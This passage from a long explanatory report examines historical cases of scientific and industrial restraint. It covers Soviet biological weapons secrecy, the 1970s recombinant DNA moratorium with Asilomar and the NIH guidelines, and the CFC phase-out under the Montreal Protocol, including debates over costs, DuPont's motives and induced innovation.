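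From that year the programme was illegal under a treaty the Soviet Union had helped write. The government told other countries that it had no biological weapons. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 68 people, officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it without inspectors. They learned how large the programme was only after Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989.

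The Soviet armed forces got surprisingly little from this effort. According to Leitenberg, the stockpiles in 1990 still contained only older, genetically unmodified germs, and the military could not deliver them anywhere in the United States beyond Alaska. Alibek disagreed, and described a 1988 meeting about arming long-range missiles with germs. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the Soviets never completed such a missile. They could not establish whom the weapons were meant to target, though many of the scientists they asked thought it was China.

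A few internal papers from the programme's last years are public because a Central Committee official kept copies. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses them to show that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners. In May 1990, after Britain and the United States had protested in private, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. According to the University of Maryland slides, Zaikov also told him that the United States was doing the same thing.

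## The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, while Soviet officials were planning to make weapons with the new genetics, the American biologists developing it worried mainly about accidents. The pause they called for in 1974 held for seven months, although no government ordered it and nobody inspected laboratories to enforce it. The scientists then worked out safety rules, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued as guidelines in 1976. By 1982 the NIH had lifted most of the restrictions.

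### The experiment that Berg stopped

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA from two organisms with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts only at a particular sequence. Many of these enzymes leave short loose strands that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, and a second enzyme seals the join. The biologist can use this method to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and put the plasmid into *E. coli*. The bacteria copy the gene as they multiply. One cell can become 100 billion in a day, according to the podcast Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025).

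In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters, into *E. coli*. She described the plan on a summer course taught by Robert Pollack, who feared that bacteria carrying the virus's genes might spread cancer among people and telephoned Berg to object. Pollack also drafted a public warning with another biologist, Joseph Sambrook, but they never sent it, according to Pollack and Cobb's *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022).

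Berg was outraged at first, but he asked friends and colleagues for their views. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily debated the hazards with him until midnight. He found no hard evidence either way. He decided he could accept the risk for himself but not for the people around him, and halted the work at the end of 1971.

Berg's group missed a discovery because it stopped alone. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, simplified the method so much that she thought a bright high school student could use it. She joined SV40 to a plasmid, but sterilised the result instead of putting it into bacteria. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), then used the method on plasmids without any virus genes. In March 1973 they got the joined DNA to multiply in *E. coli*. By October they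 had done the same with frog DNA, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Morrow had picked a frog gene that was unlikely to alarm anyone. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg learned of the frog experiment only afterwards and was upset.

In the rule H > B + p × L, a scientist's L includes the credit that goes to a competitor who continues the research. A researcher who stopped alone could lose a great deal, but nobody fell behind if everyone stopped together.

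### From the Gordon Conference to the NIH guidelines

Boyer described the first of these experiments in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Most of the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the academy to request a committee to study the hazards, but they did not ask anyone to stop work. Meanwhile, Berg, who later chaired the committee, was taking calls from scientists who wanted his materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he questioned them, he found they had not thought about the risks, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

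In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and colleagues asked scientists to pause two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Work with other animal DNA could go ahead after careful thought. Berg and colleagues admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The letter had no legal force and set no end date. The pause lasted until scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975.

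More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar and argued for three days about risks that nobody could measure. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to end the pause with or without rules. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. The organisers wrote a proposal overnight, and nearly everyone accepted it in the morning.

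The agreement allowed most of the research to resume with safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They expected the first estimates to be partly guesswork, so they wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as evidence came in. The table gives examples from their scheme.

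| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, weakened bacteria |
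| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too high for the time being | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | Scientists should not do the experiment |

The most original precaution was to weaken the bacteria so that they could barely survive outside a laboratory. The NIH later defined three grades of weakened bacteria for use with four grades of laboratory. In the middle grade, only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside, according to the National Library of Medicine. If 100 billion escaped, about 1,000 would still survive, so the NIH also required physical barriers.

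For more than a year after Asilomar, compliance depended mainly on goodwill. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He issued the guidelines on 23 June. Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that at first they bound only researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies then applied them to the research they funded, and most companies chose to follow them. The NIH had not included a procedure for revising the guidelines, so they barely changed for two and a half years.

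### What made the pause possible

The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" were doing recombinant DNA work at the time. Cohen and Boyer, whose experiment had prompted the concern, signed the 1974 letter themselves. The pause was also short and covered only some experiments, so most researchers had other work to do in the meantime.

Public funding probably mattered more for the guidelines than for the pause, since the NIH had not threatened anyone's grant in 1974. From 1976, a scientist who broke the rules could lose federal money, which paid for most of the research. The NIH penalised Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, through his grants after he tried in 1980 to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without permission. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant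 DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency could not properly both pay for the research and regulate it.

Commercial stakes were low in 1974 but already rising. That May the *New York Times* reported that engineered bacteria might make insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and persuaded Cohen that the university should seek a patent. Stanford applied in November, during the pause, on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. The application didn't break the moratorium, because the two men had already done the experiments. But Berg, who found out a few weeks before Asilomar, feared that publicity would derail the safety discussions. Cobb thinks that if the application had become known, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

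The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. Besides weapons, Baltimore ruled out discussing the genetic engineering of people. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but he wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. Scientists who disagreed about such questions could still vote together on air locks and weakened bacteria. Cobb adds that many of them accepted rules because they expected the federal government to impose harsher ones otherwise.

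A 2025 conference at the same site shows how much harder it is to reach agreement with more people and more questions. About 300 people discussed subjects ranging from biological weapons to mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Cobb reports that they could not agree on a statement for each theme. Instead, they published 27 appeals, each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 organisers chose a broad programme and did not need to decide whether to end a pause.

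### Cambridge and Congress

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the research. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt to experiments and set up a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer.

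The board visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On its advice, the city in effect wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. After months of study, these ordinary residents had reached a position close to the scientists' own, which is evidence against the fear that outsiders would simply ban the work.

But Cambridge's rules also bound private companies. *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts that in June 1982 a technician at the biotechnology firm Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. Biogen was negotiating for a plant that would grow bacteria at 100 times the scale the city allowed. The company insisted that the bacteria were harmless, but its president still took water samples from the sewers.

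Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg, who had spent years warning about the hazards, now told Congress that proposals to control the content and methods of research would discourage young scientists from entering the field.

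Some scientists did want wider rules. In a March 1977 letter held by the National Library of Medicine, Singer argued that the guidelines should cover all such research, including industry's, though she opposed separate local regulation. A committee of federal agencies concluded that only a law could extend the guidelines to everyone. Congress never passed one. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote in the full House or Senate. Scientists had lobbied hard against the bills, and Congress was divided about whether to let them regulate themselves. The lack of accidents probably helped the bills' opponents too, because each safe year made it harder to argue that the research needed a new law.

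### Insulin and the end of the restrictions

Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976. One of its first aims was to make human insulin in bacteria. Scientists at UCSF and Harvard were trying to do the same, but they used natural human DNA, which the guidelines allowed only in the most secure kind of laboratory.

The race made the rules harder to keep. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His group discovered the mistake on 4 February but studied the clones for about another month before destroying them. According to Yi, an observer in Boyer's laboratory found that for the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". One breach and one observer do not prove that cheating was common. But two years earlier, before there was a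 product to race for, the same small community had kept to a pause that carried no penalties.

Genentech found a legal way round the restrictions. Its partners at a California hospital built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying natural human DNA. The guidelines were stricter for natural genes because a piece of human or animal DNA might contain an unknown virus, a risk that synthetic genes did not carry. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists' leaders, recalled that the controversy had led them to change their plan. In September 1978 Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract for it. The restrictions led researchers to a different method, which later became fundamental to the industry.

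The evidence about safety was also changing. In 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies without any sign of harm to people or the environment. Fredrickson conceded that the original committee had lacked experts on infection, who could have explained how unlikely the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. According to Johnson, about 80% of studies used this strain. The NIH exempted many harmless experiments in January 1979, lowered the requirements for work with the laboratory strain a year later, and exempted that work altogether in July 1981.

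Baltimore and another scientist, Allan Campbell, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. The NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to make them much looser but keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Businesses had meanwhile become far more interested in recombinant DNA. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent engineered organisms. Genentech first sold shares to the public that October, and the price doubled immediately. Berg learned on the day of the sale that he had won a Nobel Prize.

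### A short delay

The restraint delayed the research only briefly. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the whole episode set research back by two or three years at most. By 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects.

It is harder to say whether the delay led to faster work later. Berg came to think that scientists' early caution may have contributed a lot to the technology's success. Without national guidelines, more cities might have written their own rules, and Fredrickson considered a patchwork of local rules one of the most serious threats to the research. But the technique was so useful that biologists and companies would have taken it up quickly anyway. The warning probably prevented some longer delays without making the field grow faster than it otherwise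 would have.

Watson thought the scientists had brought the trouble on themselves, and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". He was partly right, since the Cambridge dispute began with Harvard's plan for a special laboratory of the kind the scientists' own rules had made necessary. But they could hardly have kept the subject quiet, because in 1969 the Harvard researchers who first isolated a single gene had already called a press conference to warn about how people might misuse such work.

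### Who set the rules

The historian Luis Campos, who helped organise the 2025 conference, described three competing accounts of Asilomar in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. In the first, it was a model of responsible self-government; in the second, it needlessly disrupted science; and in the third, it was an elitist meeting that shut other people out.

The case for the first account is that scientists raised the alarm before anyone had been hurt, even though doing so set back their own work somewhat. Walters thinks this strengthened public confidence that they would be honest about other risks. In *Money and murder* (Nature, 2025), Cobb notes that the safety protocols are still in force in the United States and have influenced rules around the world. Baltimore believed things would have been much worse if the scientists had not acted.

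The critics focus more on who took part. In *Taking responsibility* (Science, 2025), Hurlbut argues that self-regulation of this kind may protect scientists' independence in the short run but has eventually produced "reactive distrust". The historian Susan Wright goes further in an email quoted in *spineless again*, a newsletter from the campaign group Biosafety Now. She says the organisers had to leave out military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls.

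The exclusion is well documented. Signer never got his invitation, and most participants did not know about the patent. Even at the meeting, the lawyer Alexander Capron told the scientists that weighing the risks of their experiments against the benefits was "a social decision". The public got a say later. Fredrickson insisted on an open hearing in February 1976, which many scientists resented. At the end of 1978, the NIH's advisory committee gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists. By then, scientists had designed the rules and the NIH was starting to loosen them.

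Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to test, since people have had many other reasons to lose confidence in scientists over fifty years. A more open meeting also probably could not have agreed on anything in four days. The narrow agenda helped the scientists settle the question of accidents quickly, but it left the other questions to institutions that could not always deal with them. In June 1982 the NIH's committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided against a ban because the 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union had signed, already prohibited such work.

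## Chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol

Evidence eased biologists' worries about recombinant DNA, but it eventually strengthened another warning from 1974. That June the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the early 1980s the danger looked smaller than people had feared, but then the damage turned out to be worse than anyone had predicted. In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and within five years they had agreed to stop producing them almost entirely.

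### How CFCs destroy ozone

A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and very stable. Companies later used them in spray cans, to make plastic foam and to clean circuit boards.

Their stability was also what made them dangerous. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Molina and Rowland worked out where they would go. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

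Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound.

With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Scientists estimated in 1971 that losing 1% of the ozone would cause an extra 7,000 cases of skin cancer a year. Some CFCs last a century or more, so the damage continues long after production stops.

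### Spray cans

The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, had almost a quarter of world capacity. One of its executives told senators that the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer was "purely speculative". DuPont and other firms paid for research and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) in *There's Money in the Air*. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

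Consumers reacted faster than the government. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, which was fairly easy because they could buy pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead. In 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from non-essential aerosols, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%.

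Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries passed similar bans, but the European Community refused. European firms said that a ban would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. The ban cost the American public little, but as European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans, DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

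### The lull and the ozone hole

In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, though there was little need for one because the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans and the new Reagan administration disliked environmental regulation. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes. In 1982 some American delegates to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew now.

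In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC aerosols. It had already banned them itself, so the proposal would have required almost no change at home. The Europeans refused again. Meanwhile, growing CFC sales for refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam more than made up for the lost sales for American spray cans.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. Researchers had expected a slow thinning over many decades, and their models could not explain a loss this large or this fast. They later found that a belt of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air over Antarctica in winter, and that icy clouds form in this air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns in spring.

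When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still debating whether CFCs or natural changes had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the hole prompted governments to act, even if it didn't give them a scientific reason to. The scientific case for limits did not depend on the hole. In 1986, a large international review had concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses.

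### The treaty

American officials wanted countries to cut CFCs by 95%, while the European Community offered only a freeze. On 16 September 1987 they compromised, agreeing to cut CFCs by 50% by 1998 and to freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for more than 90% of its CFCs. Developing countries therefore got an extra ten years, during which they could increase their use up to a limit.

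The evidence became much stronger almost as soon as the negotiators signed. Aircraft flying into the ozone hole detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. In March 1988 a panel set up by NASA reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, with more time for developing countries and a fund to help them. Two years later in Copenhagen, they moved up the deadline for rich countries to 1996.

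### Would the United States have gained by acting alone?

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would lose, and that it would have gained even if no other country had taken part. He uses EPA figures from the time and contrasts them with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases. The table shows both in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

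| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal limits, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto limits, all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto limits, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, each dollar spent on the Montreal limits would bring Americans about $170 in benefits if everyone complied, and about $65 if the United States acted alone. Most of the benefit would come from better health. The EPA expected that without controls, more than five million Americans would die by 2165 of skin cancer caused by ozone loss, and that a 50% cut in CFCs would reduce that number to about 200,000.

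Cutting CFCs in the United States alone would mainly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 with no controls, by 10.4% with American controls alone, and by 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100, it expected a loss of 50% with no controls and 49% with American controls alone, because other countries would by then be producing most of the CFCs.

The benefits of acting alone would have covered the costs even if they had been sixty times smaller than the EPA estimated. That margin matters because the EPA may have wanted to make the treaty look good, and projecting cancer deaths to 2165 takes a lot of guesswork. Unilateral feasibility was therefore high. In the rule H > B + p × L, the harm avoided (H) was far greater than the benefit forgone (B), and giving up CFCs did not make a country easier to attack. Many countries cut their emissions earlier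 and further than the treaty required, though Sunstein admits that some may have done so because they knew the treaty was coming.

The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, which would multiply the benefits by 2.6 at no extra cost. Other countries were less sure they would gain by acting alone. Skin cancer, for example, mostly threatens people with light skin, so many developing countries had less to gain and wanted help with the costs.

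Kyoto's costs far outweighed its benefits. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, partly because developing countries had no limits. Other economists dispute such estimates, and the benefits look much larger to anyone who gives more weight to future generations. Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimate in 2000, too late to influence the Senate, which had voted 95–0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. Senators could see without a precise estimate that Kyoto would be expensive.

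Britain and the United States also switched positions between the ozone and climate treaties, which fits Sunstein's argument. Britain had resisted the ozone treaty, which threatened its exports, but it supported Kyoto, and by 1997 its greenhouse gas emissions were already 5% below their 1990 level. The United States, which had led on ozone, held back on climate.

Reiner Grundmann, who studies science and technology, argues in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann, 2012) that Sunstein has misread the American decision and that cost-benefit analysis played no decisive role in it. In his account, officials at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and the United Nations wanted strict controls and got them despite resistance from the White House. He thinks chance also helped, for instance when German voters elected Greens to parliament for the first time and the European Community then stopped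 opposing a treaty.

Sunstein and Grundmann both rely on a book by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Benedick called a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break" in the argument inside the administration, because it found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than controls would cost. But the Senate had already voted 80–2 to ask Reagan to stand by "the United States' original position", so officials had proposed deep cuts before the economists settled the argument. The study probably helped officials keep a position they had taken for other reasons.

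Reagan's motives are uncertain. The economist Eugenie Dugoua notes in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2021) that Reagan overruled members of his administration to approve the treaty, and that he had twice had skin cancer removed. Some people think the cancer influenced his decision.

Even if Grundmann is right about what persuaded officials, the treaty's low cost still mattered, because officials who wanted strict controls on CFCs faced much weaker opposition than they would have if the controls had been as expensive as Kyoto's.

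### DuPont changes its position

In September 1986 the industry's lobby group supported an international limit on CFC production, and DuPont followed. The company said it was acting on the science. That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, had started to test what would happen if production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario and recommended holding production at its existing level.

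Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered too, because CFCs had become a poor business. After aerosol sales collapsed, American factories could make more CFCs than they could sell, and prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. DuPont had to give its large customers big discounts. According to Dugoua, CFCs brought in only 2.2% of the company's revenue in 1986.

DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the most common CFCs. The substitutes were hard to make and needed factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont would have few competitors. But customers would not pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to limit CFCs. Customers had little reason to fight the change, because the refrigerant was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold rise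 in the price of the refrigerant would add $18, or 3%, to the cost of the refrigerator.

DuPont had given up research on substitutes a few years earlier because of their high price. By 1986 the ozone hole had made regulation likely, and that high price became a reason to support limits. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and Steed believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. An American law would have hurt DuPont but not its European rivals, as the aerosol ban had. A treaty would bind them all, and DuPont hoped it would also be less strict. The prospect of profit helps explain why DuPont stopped resisting, but that prospect existed only because of the warning about ozone.

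Profit alone can't explain the treaty, because European producers had the same long-term interest in expensive substitutes and still opposed deep cuts. *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (Grundmann, 1998) criticises explanations that rely either on one company's search for profit or on agreement among scientists. ICI, too, later came to see substitutes as an opportunity, and by 1990 the European Community wanted a complete phase-out.

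In March 1988, within days of the report on ozone loss in the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may well be true, since DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future business would be in substitutes.

DuPont made less from CFC substitutes than it had hoped. Electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or found ways to avoid cleaning them, instead of waiting for DuPont's product. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone. DuPont had expected HCFCs to meet up to 40% of future demand.

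### Did the substitutes already exist?

European producers suspected in 1986 that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes. Many later writers have also argued that the technology came before the treaty. Sunstein writes that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, and Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* dates the advances to well before it. If they are right, governments banned something that companies were ready to give up. Benedick, however, thought the treaty had pushed companies into research they would not otherwise have done.

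Dugoua tested these claims by counting the American patents and scientific articles that named any of 14 chemicals experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. General growth in chemical research could also have raised these counts, so she compared the substitutes with 28 hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Patents and articles about the two groups had followed similar trends before 1987. She then measured how much more the counts rose for the substitutes than for the pollutants after the treaty, a method called difference-in-differences.

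Before the Montreal Protocol, an average of 5.4 patents a year mentioned each CFC substitute. From 1988 to 1992, the number was about 21 a year higher than expected from the comparison, an increase of roughly 400%. Scientific articles increased by about 500%.

Many patents mention several substitutes, so this method counts some patents more than once. Dugoua therefore also grouped the 14 substitutes together and counted each patent once. She compared the group with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. The increases were smaller, at about 135% for patents and 180% for articles, but both still more than doubled.

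Patents on the substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed, which Dugoua takes as evidence that companies had not already invented the substitutes and kept them secret. If they had, she argues, they would have hurried to patent their inventions before a competitor did, and the number of patents would have jumped within months. Within weeks of the signing, though, DuPont and another American company, Allied, applied for some patents that other inventors later cited often, so these two probably had a head start. Consumer pressure is also an unlikely explanation for the rise, because patents rose just as sharply for substitutes that consumers never come across, such as those used in industrial cooling.

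Dugoua can't separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other events after 1987. The increase in patents became statistically significant only in 1989, after scientists had found ozone loss in the north and DuPont had promised to stop producing CFCs. Some of the research was probably a response to these events. Her results are much better evidence that companies had not finished the work before the treaty than that the treaty itself caused the increase.

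Both sides of the dispute are partly right. Chemists had known about the most promising substitutes for decades, but they still had to test whether these were toxic, learn to make them cheaply in large amounts and adapt equipment to use them. In 1986 the industry thought this would take about five years. Dugoua's revised study, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), adds that some early cuts were cheap because users could recycle CFCs or waste less of them. Countries could not give up CFCs completely until there were new chemicals for refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments could therefore promise a 50% cut in 1987 without knowing how they would eliminate CFCs, and the research that followed made a full ban look affordable a few years later.

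### Trade with non-members

A country outside the treaty could have undermined it by making CFCs for other countries. DuPont had warned that producers might move to countries that did not sign. The treaty therefore restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them, such as refrigerators. It also raised the possibility of banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards.

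As more countries joined, these rules made staying outside the protocol more costly. A producer in a non-member country could sell CFCs only to other non-members, so it lost customers each time one of them joined. The rules also reduced the risk of unfair competition for members, since a company could not escape the limits by moving abroad and selling its products back to them.

*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that the treaty had about 170 members by 2000. Every country has since joined. It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed to this, because developing countries also got money and extra time. The Kyoto Protocol had no trade penalties, and in 2003 most of the European Union countries that had ratified it were far from their targets, though they still had several years to meet them.

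Cheating is also easier to detect with CFCs than with biological weapons. Companies that make CFCs need customers, unlike a secret germ laboratory, and scientists can measure the gases in the air anywhere in the world. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

### Methyl bromide

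Governments found it much harder to give up methyl bromide, a gas that farmers put into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries. Its bromine destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine does, and in 1992 the treaty's members agreed to control the gas. Rich countries later promised to stop most uses by 2005, with exemptions where farmers had no practical alternative. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 that covered more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. Some Californian strawberry growers kept using methyl bromide until 2016.

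Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, contrasts this delay with the end of almost 95% of CFC use. The treaty and the type of damage were the same, but the businesses were in very different positions. DuPont could sell the replacement for its own product, whereas strawberry growers would have to buy replacements that often worked less well while competitors in developing countries could keep using methyl bromide until 2015. Switching cost a refrigerator manufacturer little, but a grower who switched risked losing part of the crop.

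Opponents of the methyl bromide phase-out also had a better scientific argument than DuPont had in the late 1980s. The oceans release methyl bromide naturally, which made it harder to judge how much damage farmers were doing. That uncertainty may have contributed to the delay, but commercial stakes probably account for much of it. The treaty still exempts methyl bromide used to kill pests in goods for export.

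### The ozone layer today

The treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). If countries keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates appear in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. They come from the latest full edition, from 2022, of the official ozone assessment it publishes with the United Nations Environment Programme every four years. The full version of the next edition, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026*, is due at the end of 2026.

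The size of the hole varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). An unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) reports that it was not as deep as other large holes. Scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century, and they think the 2026 hole would have been even larger without the treaty.

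Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one group of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone the way CFCs do, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Treaty members are now reducing HFC use while they finish phasing out HCFCs, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Governments assumed that only about 0.5% of these would escape into the air, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found much higher emissions. The share is about 3.6%, according to the Eos article *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, partly because factories use these chemicals to make the gases that replaced CFCs and HCFCs. If the leaks continue at this level, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery by 6 to 11 years.

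## Public backlash against nuclear power and genetically modified crops

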